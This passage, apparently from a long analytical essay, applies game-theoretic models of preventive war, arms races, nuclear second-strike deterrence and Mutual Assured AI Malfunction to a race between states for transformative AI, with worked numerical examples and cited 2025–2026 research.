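In the table where f is 0.05, state 1 gains 0.06 by holding back rather than attacking if state 2 also holds back, and loses 0.04 by holding back if state 2 attacks. It therefore holds back as long as it puts the chance of an attack below 0.6. This limit drops to 0.2 when f is 0.10 and to zero when f is 0.125, at which point no safe division remains.

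Schelling found that fear does not spiral in this model. If both probabilities are under the limit, each side can see that the other has no reason to strike out of fear, and the danger stays what it was at the start. If either is over the limit, both sides attack at once, one because it fears a mistake and the other because it knows the first will attack.

Small risks can still add up to the limit. Schelling also compared the same limit with the total risk when the sides take turns and each turn carries some chance of an irrational attack. At 5 percent per turn, the cumulative risk passes a limit of 0.6 after eighteen turns. Two rivals who expect a long standoff on alert may therefore have reason to strike at the beginning, even though the risk on any single day is small.

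Schelling got his original spiral, between an armed householder and an armed burglar, only by dropping the assumption that both men act on calculation. If nervousness makes each man more likely to fire, and each can see the other getting nervous, then each man's chance of firing raises the other's. How far this describes governments is an open question, but a commander with minutes to interpret a radar screen is more like the nervous householder than the calculating one.

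Schelling concluded that a state can gain by giving up its ability to surprise its enemy. Suppose f is 0.10 and state 2 has a 0.3 chance of attacking by mistake. That chance is over the limit of 0.2, so state 1 strikes first, state 2 foresees this and strikes too, and state 1 gets 0.24. If state 1 could never catch state 2 off guard, attacking would be worth only 0.24 to state 1 and waiting would be worth 0.286. State 1 would wait, state 2 would know this, and both would be better off. Schelling therefore argued that a state should be willing to pay to improve its enemy's warning system.

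### When talk is enough

In Schelling's model, both sides know how likely the other is to attack without good reason. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, dropped this assumption, and the spiral reappeared. In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon, though Baliga and Sjöström note that the model can also describe a decision to attack. A state that builds alone gains µ, the value of having the more advanced weapon. A state that doesn't build while its rival does loses L. Building costs c, which differs between states, and each state knows only its own cost.

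Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, µ is 0.05 and L is 1.5. The 5 percent of states with a cost below 0.05 will build whatever they expect their rival to do. The other 95 percent would rather nobody built. But a state facing a 5 percent chance that its rival builds will also build if its own cost is below about 0.12, so about 12 percent of states build. Every state can work this out, so the share that builds rises to 23 percent, then 38, 60, 92 and finally 100.

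The cascade reaches everyone if, for every c, the chance that a rival's cost is below c is at least c/L. It stops early if low costs are rare enough. For example, if the chance of a cost below c were c² instead of c, only about 0.3 percent of states would build.

Treaties in this model are only messages, since nobody enforces them. Baliga and Sjöström showed that these messages can still carry information, unlike the costless announcements in Fearon's model, even though every state wants its rival to disarm whatever it plans to do itself. A state with a middling cost mostly wants to do the same as its rival, so it gains most from finding out what the rival will do. With the numbers above, the following behaviour is an equilibrium.

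| Cost of building | Share of states | Message | Builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | 12.5 percent | conciliatory | always |
| 0.125 to 0.375 | 25 percent | aggressive | only if the rival's message was conciliatory |
| Above 0.375 | 62.5 percent | conciliatory | only if the rival's message was aggressive |

An aggressive message loses a state some goodwill but removes the uncertainty. If both states send one, each learns that the other isn't among the most aggressive, and neither builds. If both send conciliatory messages, each knows that its rival is either peaceful or very aggressive, not in between. Ruling out the states in between stops the cascade of distrust, so peaceful states risk trusting their rivals.

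In this example, the chance that neither state builds rises from zero to about 45 percent when the states can talk. It would be about two in three if µ were 0.01, and it approaches certainty as µ shrinks towards zero. Once µ passes about 0.056, this pattern of messages is no longer an equilibrium.

Baliga and Sjöström consider Hitler an example of the most aggressive type. In 1935 he agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of the British fleet, and he signed other agreements he did not mean to keep. Britain had made a sincere proposal to an earlier German government when Winston Churchill suggested a "naval holiday" for 1913, but Germany responded with hostility and the naval race continued. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that both sides may have been sincere about the 1963 test ban treaty.

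Talk does not have this effect when the advantage from going first is large, as they acknowledge. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and talk cannot reassure a state that knows its rival would attack even if the rival felt safe. Talk would not help much with faulty warning systems either, because the problem there is false readings rather than either side's intentions.

### How large an invention advantage is, and how long it lasts

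µ is a small invention advantage, but for a transformative technology the advantage might be large. Its size depends partly on how much room for error the second state has. Jervis reports that in the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the margin of safety was wide enough that the United States would not be in danger even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters replied that "if we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two camps disagreed about how long a lead would last and what the leader could do with it.

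Among these factors, people have measured how fast a rival can copy advances in AI. Two reports from the autumn of 2026 differ on whether the American lead over China is shrinking or growing. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by 3 percent on LiveBench, a set of test questions, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* describes an American lead that had begun to widen and might reach nine months. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief puts the gap at two to three months, down from more than a year.

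| Comparison | Gap | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (81.1) and Anthropic's best score (83.4) on LiveBench | 3 percent | The Straits Times |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (47) and Claude Fable 5.2 (65) on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | 28 percent | Tom's Hardware |
| GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, estimated by Epoch AI | six to seven months | Tom's Hardware |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the leading models, estimated by Mozilla in September | three to six months | Tom's Hardware |

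Part of the disagreement arises because the 3 percent and 28 percent figures come from different tests and models, and Artificial Analysis had recently added benchmarks on which Chinese models did somewhat worse. A percentage is also a poor guide to time, since two models near the top of a test can score similarly yet be many months apart. Even on LiveBench, only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese.

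The rest is real change in the length of the lead. Chinese developers are widely believed to have learned from American models by distillation, training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, though several of them deny it. American developers have been making distillation harder. The United States has also tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Reuters reported that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had delayed releases for lack of computing power. The length of an AI lead therefore depends partly on policy and can change by several months within a single season.

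These figures don't measure how long it would take to turn a better model into military power. The Cipher Brief's article argues that the advantage may go to whoever puts AI into use across its armed forces fastest. It says that American military certification of a model can take over a year, while the Chinese government reviews models before their public release. The article is advocacy and gives no figure for the Chinese side, but for any two states, a shorter delay in fielding models could outweigh a lead in developing them. Suppose one state leads by six months but needs fourteen months to field a new model, while its rival needs six. The rival would have the model in service two months earlier.

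Whether early leads compound matters even more. If a rival always follows the same path six months behind, the gap in ability depends on how fast ability is growing. When ability doubles every year, six months is a factor of about 1.4. If AI systems sped up AI research until ability doubled every month, the same six months would be a factor of 64. A lead that looks modest now could therefore become decisive even if it stayed six months long. It could also lengthen if the leader stopped publishing the models from which others learn. The Cipher Brief's article argues instead that AI has no single threshold beyond which an advantage becomes decisive or permanent.

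States act on the lead they believe they have, which may differ from the measured one. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a GovAI researcher who studies Chinese AI policy, discusses a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Chinese models had consistently trailed in evaluations over the previous year, but people kept describing China as catching up. Qian attributes this to anxiety and a habit of mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements. If that's right, a longer lead won't necessarily make the leader feel able to slow down.

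### What each advantage does to cooperation

The larger the attack advantage, the harder peace is to keep. A larger advantage narrows the range of safe divisions, lowers the level of suspicion at which a state strikes first, and past a certain point makes reassurance useless. It can also change the effect of threats. In their survey, Baliga and Sjöström consider a state that seizes disputed ground before its rival can. If this brings little military benefit, the contest is like a game of chicken, and toughness may make the other side back down. If the benefit is large, the contest can become a stag hunt, in which toughness frightens the other side into moving too. Most remedies are physical, such as dispersing and protecting forces and giving both sides better warning.

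The advantage from inventing first has a less regular effect. Suppose two equal states each hold half the good and may race for a technology that will let the winner claim more. Each has an equal chance of winning and minds losing ground more than it enjoys gaining it, for instance because it values a share at the square root of its size. Half the good is then worth 0.71 to each. If the winner would end up with 0.6 and the loser with 0.4, racing is worth 0.70, almost as much as not racing, so neither has much reason to negotiate. If the split would be 0.95 and 0.05, racing is worth only 0.60, the same as a certain share of 0.36, so both states would give up a substantial part of their half to avoid the race.

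A state also needs better odds before it will race for the larger prize. It would prefer racing to an equal split if it thought its chance of winning was above about 53 percent for the small prize, or 64 percent for the large one. So a very large invention advantage favours talks when neither side can be sure of winning. This is one reason the measured gaps matter for diplomacy. Both states have something to fear when a lead of two or three months may soon vanish, but a state whose lead looks secure may see no reason to negotiate.

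This argument requires that states fear losing. A state that valued each share in proportion to its size would value an even race at 0.5 whatever the prize, and its only reason to avoid the race would be the expense. A large prize also increases the temptation to cheat. If one state stopped and the other secretly continued, the cheater would get an outcome it valued at 0.97, compared with 0.77 when the prize is small. The fear of losing that leads both states to negotiate would therefore also make each doubt that the other would keep the agreement.

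Jervis thought cooperation had the best chance when a state would lose little if its partner cheated for a while but a great deal if cooperation broke down altogether. Talks might therefore still succeed despite an advantage from inventing first if the technology takes years to become useful and outsiders can see the work in progress, because the honest state would have time to notice cheating and restart its own work. If the decisive step takes weeks and happens out of sight, the choice is much closer to the one the gunslingers face.

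## How nuclear retaliation changes the calculation

Two rivals cannot trust each other if a surprise attack would leave the victim unable to retaliate. Nuclear states have tried to escape this problem by building a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate with unacceptable damage. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) defines mutual assured destruction as the condition in which two rivals both have this ability and both know it. Neither can then gain by striking first, even if it has many more weapons than the other.

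### Why a small arsenal protects a weak state

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to AGI, gives a simple formula for a nuclear first strike. Let π be the probability that the strike destroys the rival's whole arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of launching it. The attacker breaks even when the prize is worth

V = [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

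If the attacker loses almost nothing by launching, and retaliation would do it 20 times as much harm as the prize is worth, a strike is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 20/21, or about 95 percent. If the harm would be 100 times the prize's value, the threshold is about 99 percent.

To rule out nuclear retaliation, a first strike must destroy every one of the defender's nuclear weapons. Suppose the defender has 50 submarines and launchers, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all 50 is about 61 percent. To raise that to 95 percent, the attacker would need a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one.

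The size of the attacker's own army and economy matters here only if it helps raise π. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon uses the example of North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy. Before 1945, such a state would have been helpless against a determined major power unless it had a strong ally. North Korea can now deter an invasion on its own, and American superiority in warheads and soldiers has not made it give up its weapons programme. Fearon takes the explanation from Schelling: a state with nuclear weapons can devastate a country's cities without first defeating its army.

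States hide their nuclear weapons in different ways. The United States keeps missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, and also has bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described these arrangements in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Each arrangement is meant to keep any single failure or discovery from exposing the whole arsenal.

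### Contests in risk-taking

If two states can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, neither can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over a disputed island, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. Schelling argued that a state could instead threaten to raise the risk of a war that neither side fully controls. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* quotes his description of this tactic as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war". A state might put its forces on alert or send ships through a blockade. Either move could lead to a war its leaders did not intend, and that possibility puts pressure on the other side.

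Suppose a state that holds firm wins a prize worth v unless war breaks out, which has probability r and does damage D. Backing down gives it nothing. The state will hold firm if (1 − r)v is more than rD, that is, if r is less than v/(v + D). If nuclear war would do damage of 20 to each side, a state that values the prize at 1 will accept a risk of up to about 5 percent, and a state that values it at 3 will accept up to about 13 percent. The second state will therefore outlast the first, even if it has a smaller army and a weaker economy.

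Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which states bid by accepting risk. In these auctions, how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as its conventional strength. Kim Jong Un, for example, probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Winter-Levy argues that this gives Washington limited leverage on the issues that matter most to Moscow.

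Bidding in this auction is itself dangerous. In the example, state 1 gives up when the risk reaches about 5 percent, but by then both sides have already run that risk. Neither state can see the other's limit, so each has a reason to seem more determined than it is, and both may go further than they would if they knew each other's limits.

### Retaliation in the preventive-war formula

Under the earlier thresholds, very patient states have no reason for a preventive attack once d, the share of the good that war destroys, reaches one half. In the running example, where the discount factor is 0.9, the threshold is 0.375. A nuclear war could push d far past that and even above 1, because the loss of several cities could exceed the value of whatever the states were disputing. Even victory would then be worse than conceding everything.

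The prospect of a destructive war also protects the declining state after the shift. Suppose state 1 is certain to win any war from next year on. If war destroyed a fifth of the good, state 1 could get 8 of the 10 by fighting, so it would leave state 2 at most 2. If war destroyed four fifths, state 1 could get only 2 by fighting, so it would concede as much as 8 to avoid war.

State 2 may not get that much, because the outcome depends on bargaining. A state that is sure to lose expects nothing from war, so if state 1 could make a take-it-or-leave-it demand, state 2 would accept a deal that gave it almost nothing. A surviving nuclear force lets state 2 resist such a demand by raising the risk of war until state 1 prefers to make concessions. State 2's protection therefore depends on its willingness to run that risk as well as on its weapons, and Powell's condition describes the best outcome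 for state 2.

Powell's model assumes that a war next year would destroy as much as a war today. Suppose instead that the technology would let its owner win a later war at no cost, by disarming its rival or blocking all retaliation. State 1 could then take everything from next year on, so waiting would be worth only this year's income of 1 to state 2. Attacking now would be worth 0.7 × (1 − d) × 10, or 7(1 − d), which is more than 1 as long as d is below 6/7, or about 0.86.

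| Share of the good that war today destroys | Value to state 2 of attacking now | Value of waiting if a later war would be as destructive | Value of waiting if state 1 could win a later war at no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 8.2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 9.1 | 1 |

When war today would destroy half or four fifths of the good, state 2 attacks only if the technology would end its ability to retaliate. More patient states would accept more destruction, up to about 99 percent of the good with a discount factor of 0.99. A government that thought subjugation was worse than getting nothing might accept even more. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that states might consider the risk of nuclear escalation worth taking to avoid a threat to their sovereignty.

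For AGI, the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes the dangerous case, in which whoever comes second gets almost nothing and has no credible second strike. Patell and Guest are more doubtful, because a decisive strategic advantage would mean cutting the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptable level, and that would require many demanding technical conditions to hold.

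### Disarming strikes and perfect defences

Fearon argues that advanced AI will not end mutual vulnerability. To do so, it would have to give its owner either a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. He sets aside scenarios in which AI can do anything that physics allows, since no policy could protect against every such threat. Other writers think that limits on what AI could do are hard to know in advance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who credit a superintelligence with powers people have usually ascribed to gods. The paper compares humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon's answer is that some limits hold for any intelligence. For example, if a general privately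 tosses a coin to choose a route, no adversary can know the choice before the order goes out.

To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to find all the defender's submarines at sea at the same moment. Seawater blocks radar, sound travels unpredictably through it, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. Winter-Levy notes that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could ruin the attack. AI could narrow the search by combining sonar, magnetic and satellite data, and it could also help find trucks carrying missiles. But even without equally good AI, the defender could play recorded submarine noise underwater, build dummy launchers or cover roads with netting.

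Fearon adds that a worried state could move its submarines into lakes, such as Lake Baikal or Lake Superior, where foreign navies could not follow them. His main argument, though, is that nobody could rehearse a disarming strike against the real target, and thousands of steps would have to go right the first time. He doesn't see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success, and a leader would have to rely on that estimate before launching hundreds of nuclear weapons.

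An attacker might try to block the order to retaliate instead of destroying the weapons. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on command networks the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, and the hardest to assess. An attacker could not test its malicious code on the real network without risking discovery, and a rival might read the intrusion as the start of a nuclear attack. Fearon thinks that states could isolate these systems more thoroughly from outside networks, and that disabling them would only delay retaliation anyway. Retaliation may not require a working command system. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may tell their commanders what to do if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed.

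Missile defence has to stop warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, usually within half an hour. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon suggests that states could smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's territory the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Stopping these too would require watching nearly every port and border without a mistake.

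Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list five national security problems that AGI could pose, starting with the sudden emergence of "decisive wonder weapons". The others include a shift in the global balance of power and easier access to weapons of mass destruction for non-experts. Fearon considers wonder weapons and a decisive shift in power too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or an attack on a rival's programme. He worries more about what terrorists and other small groups could do with AGI.

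### Geist's computational argument

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, gives a more general reason to doubt that AI could find every hidden weapon. Herbert Lin's review *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025) summarizes the argument of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Geist argues in part that sensors fail and enemies plant false reports, so an analyst needs a theory about which data to discount, and that theory has to come from somewhere other than the data. In a radio interview carried by KBIA (2023), he said that no one can make up for missing knowledge "just by buying a bigger computer".

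The other part is the amount of computing required. Many different arrangements of enemy forces fit the same sensor readings. More data would rule some of them out but would also make the calculation larger. In the worst case, the work grows faster than any realistic supply of computing power, and the answer could come years too late to help plan a strike. Suppose a country has 50 vehicles, each either a launcher or a decoy, and the evidence about each depends on what the others are. There are about 10¹⁵ possible combinations, and ten more decoys would multiply that number by 1,024.

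Lin notes that the result applies to the worst case, so many real situations may be easier, and that approximate answers often take far less computing than exact ones. These qualifications matter a great deal for ordinary battlefield intelligence but less for a disarming strike. The defender will hide its weapons in ways that make the problem as hard as possible, and an approximate answer that misses one submarine may miss 200 warheads. Even so, the computational half of the argument looks weaker than the half about unreliable data. Proofs that a problem is intractable usually rest on unproved assumptions, and better algorithms could allow an attacker to solve larger cases, although they could not identify which reports an enemy had faked.

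AI can also help with deception. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argued that technologies of misdirection appeared to be winning. According to a review in Insight Turkey, Geist's book develops this into the idea of "fog-of-war machines", which combine AI-generated fakes with spoofed signals and radar deception. Lin thinks the defender also has an advantage because it can test countermeasures against its own forces, while the attacker has to guess what those countermeasures are.

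### The case that second-strike forces will erode

Warnings about the end of mutual assured destruction predate today's AI. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that two leading scholars made the claim in 2006 and repeated it 17 years later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest version of the claim about AI, writing that its military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He thought a lead of only months could be enough.

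The most detailed recent version of this argument is *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026). Govind Pimpale, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that disarming strikes have been physically possible but too expensive. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leading state could then build radar satellites to find missile trucks and detect submarine wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. He also thinks more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could reduce the death toll from a strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral restraint on using nuclear weapons.

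Pimpale's economic argument depends on how much each side must spend to offset the other's spending. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is a losing strategy. He argues that cheap AI labour could cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million. That would be a hundredfold fall, but he predicts only a tenfold one, which would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile and leave both more expensive than the attacker's decoys.

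Even the tenfold fall in costs would take more than automating desk work. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale cites, between 31 and 51 percent of spending goes on producing and launching their products, and the rest on research and administration. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, it would also have to cut production and launch costs by two thirds or more. Pimpale thinks much of this is possible, because satellite components such as orientation sensors cost many times more than the parts inside them.

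An attacker may also settle for less than complete success. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute between theorists who think that even a few surviving warheads make victory meaningless and officials who see a large difference between losing two cities and losing 20. If the officials are right, partial improvements in missile defence and targeting matter a great deal. In the first-strike formula, reducing the expected damage from retaliation from 20 times the value of the prize to twice its value would lower the required chance of a perfect strike from 95 percent to 67 percent.

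The time a defender has to respond may matter more than any single technology. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first of America's new missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If AI greatly sped up research, a rival might find weaknesses faster than the defender could change its submarine fleet. Netting and decoys take far less time, but they may not be enough against every new method. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a window of vulnerability could open if AI advanced faster than governments adapted. During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters near Iceland, but it never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

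A rival would notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors and could begin to respond, but it might not notice an AI system that suddenly made better use of data its enemy already had. This makes secret advances in intelligence analysis a more plausible source of surprise than the large construction projects Pimpale describes. The state that made the advance would still have to trust it without a test, as Fearon argues.

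### Fears that are wrong but still dangerous

A state must be nearly certain that a disarming strike would succeed before launching one, but its rival can fear such a strike at much lower odds. Suppose war today would destroy half the good, and state 2 is unsure whether the technology would end its ability to retaliate. Using the figures in the table, waiting is worth 5.5 to state 2 if it keeps that ability and 1 if it loses it, while attacking is worth 3.5. State 2 therefore attacks if it thinks the chance of losing its deterrent is above 44 percent. If war would destroy four fifths of the good, that threshold rises to 94 percent. In the less destructive case, a state could go to war to prevent a capability that more likely than not would never exist.

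Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in his chapter of the same collection that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the technology itself. He advises a leading state with an insecure rival not to exaggerate what AGI could do militarily. He doubts that the American government could do much to prevent such exaggeration, because companies seeking investment have strong reasons to make large claims. Mitre, Predd and their co-editors likewise ask how perceptions of AGI will affect states even if Fearon is right about the technology.

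Mistaken beliefs could also make a crisis more dangerous even if no one planned an attack. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely and worries more about reciprocal fear in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues agree that unjustified worries could make states quick to launch. A government that doubted its deterrent might let lower-ranking officers launch missiles, drive its launchers faster or order its forces to launch as soon as they detected an attack. Each of these steps would make retaliation more certain but raise the chance of an accidental war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that the mere impression that a rival could find hidden warheads might undermine deterrence.

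Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear state going to war over an apparently harmless computing project. They think this could change if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, noting that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Mueller notes that China's leaders might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first and then copy them, in which case an attack would destroy what they hoped to steal.

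### Conflict below the nuclear level

Nuclear deterrence may make smaller conflicts easier to start, because a state that is confident its rival won't begin a nuclear war may feel free to use limited force. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015) formalises it with a model in which a state that uses more military power improves its position but also raises the risk of nuclear war. In the model, a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the side that cares more about the outcome.

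Preventive war becomes possible again if both sides expect it to stay limited. A short war over a border province might destroy only a tenth of the province's value, and for very patient states a shift of 0.11 in the odds would be enough to make an attack worthwhile. But if the war had a 2 percent chance of escalating to a nuclear exchange in which the two sides lost 20 times the province's value, the expected loss would rise from a tenth of that value to about half. Most shifts in power would then no longer justify an attack.

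States look for ways to use force that keep the risk of nuclear retaliation low. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a conventional threat can coerce a nuclear-armed rival only if the state making it can succeed without escalating further than it wants to. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* presents a formal model in which states may fight a conventional war over an asset even though the war could accidentally escalate to a nuclear exchange.

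Advanced AI could matter a great deal in this range even if Fearon is right. He expects that the first states to use it well on the battlefield may be able to seize or hold marginal territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, distinguishes between "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, and a "strategic monopoly" that would overturn it. A rival might think subnuclear dominance was bad enough to act against, using methods that seem unlikely to provoke a nuclear response, such as a cyberattack on a data centre. Mueller thinks such attacks are much harder to deter than a major war.

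## Threatening to stop a rival's programme

In the examples so far, state 1 was going to gain power whatever it did, and only state 2 had a decision to make. But a state usually gains a transformative technology by choosing to build it, and it may choose not to if it expects a rival to attack. Debs and Monteiro added this choice to the theory of preventive war in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, not economic growth.

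### Visible and hidden programmes

A simplified version of their model has four steps.

1. State 1 decides whether to build the technology, which costs it something.
2. State 2 looks for evidence. If state 1 is building, state 2 finds evidence with probability q. If state 1 isn't building, there is nothing to find.
3. State 2 either attacks or offers state 1 a share of this year's good, and state 1 accepts or fights.
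4. If there has been no war, any programme begun in step 1 succeeds the next year, and state 2 makes its later offers under the new balance of power.

In the running example, the technology raises state 1's chance of winning a war from 0.3 to 0.7, and war destroys a fifth of a good worth 10 in total. Suppose state 1 has to spend 0.5 to build the technology. If q is 1, state 2 is certain to see the programme. If state 1 builds, state 2 attacks, because it expects 5.6 from war and at most 4.96 from waiting. State 1 would then get 2.4 from the war minus the 0.5 it spent, or 1.9. It can get 2.4 at peace by not building, so it doesn't build, and state 2 never has to carry out its threat.

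The threat works only if it is credible. If war would destroy more than about a quarter of the good, state 2 would rather accept the shift than fight, and state 1 could build openly.

Suppose instead that state 2 might miss the programme and attacks only when it has evidence. An undetected programme is worth 5.28 to state 1, which is 2.88 more than it gets without one. State 1 will therefore build if the chance of escaping detection, multiplied by 2.88, is more than 0.5. This holds when q, the chance of detection, is below about 0.83.

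State 2 can work this out too. If it were sure that state 1 was building, it would attack without evidence. But if state 1 were sure of that attack, it wouldn't build, and state 2 would have no reason to attack. In equilibrium, neither state can be sure what the other will do. If state 2 has seen no evidence of a programme, it is indifferent between attacking and waiting when it thinks the chance of a hidden one is 69 percent. The table shows the result when q is 0.5.

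| | War destroys 0.2 of the good | War destroys 0.1 of the good |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 builds | 82 percent | 47 percent |
| State 2 attacks after seeing no evidence | 65 percent | 69 percent |
| State 2 attacks a state 1 that was not building | 12 percent | 37 percent |

When war is less destructive, state 2 will attack on weaker suspicion. This makes state 1 build less often, so more of the attacks hit a state that was not building. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion in general form, with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as their example.

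Better intelligence reduces the risk of war, but not steadily. When war destroys a fifth of the good, raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the chance of a mistaken war from 12 percent to 1 percent. The total chance of war falls only from 80 percent to 77 percent, because state 1 still builds and state 2 now usually catches it. War disappears only once q exceeds 0.83.

The ability to hide its programme doesn't help state 1 in this example. State 1's expected payoff stays at 2.4, while state 2's falls from 7.6 to 5.6. The two would therefore have an extra 2.0 to share if state 1 could make its programme visible.

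### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Nuclear states can't easily threaten each other with preventive war, because the war could harm them more than the shift in power would. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes a smaller threat. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would respond to a rival's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI by sabotaging the project, using methods that range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper argues that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because such projects are fairly easy to disrupt.

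Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, defend the proposal in a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They point out that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that most laboratories have poor security and that other states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

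*Superintelligence Strategy* mainly seeks to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. The paper predicts that this would either turn a small lead into an overwhelming one or leave nobody in control of the result. Under its proposal, states would tell each other which projects they consider threatening and respond to a worrying one with increasingly serious interference. They would judge these projects by watching computing power, chips, data centres and the work of leading scientists. They would also place data centres away from cities, avoid hardening them in ways a rival could take for a drastic escalation, and gradually introduce inspections.

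Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM calls for action before a rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also expect less of MAIM than of nuclear deterrence, because MAIM would only need to hold off a dangerous race for some years, until states could move to a verifiable arrangement.

MAIM has to meet two conditions. The threat must be credible, so state 2 must gain more from sabotage than it loses. Let β be the probability state 2 gives to the project being a real bid for dominance, s the chance that sabotage works, G the gain from stopping a real bid and C the cost of acting, including any retaliation. State 2 will act if

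β × s × G > C.

The threat must also be strong enough to deter state 1. In the running example, state 1 will give up the project only if the chance that state 2 notices in time and succeeds in stopping it, q × s, is above 0.83. If state 2 had a 90 percent chance of each, the product would be 0.81, and state 1 would still build.

Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has tried to estimate how likely such a regime is. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China threatening sabotage:

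- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
- China will then act, and its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent, if the claim above is true).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent, if both are true).

Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. Delaney counts China as acting only if its attacks cause a delay, so this figure leaves out the case in which the threat works best, where the United States holds back because it expects attacks. Delaney treats whether MAIM would be desirable as a separate question. Someone who thought that making superintelligence safe would require a long pause might welcome MAIM despite the danger of war, while someone more afraid of nuclear winter might not.

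### What rivals can see

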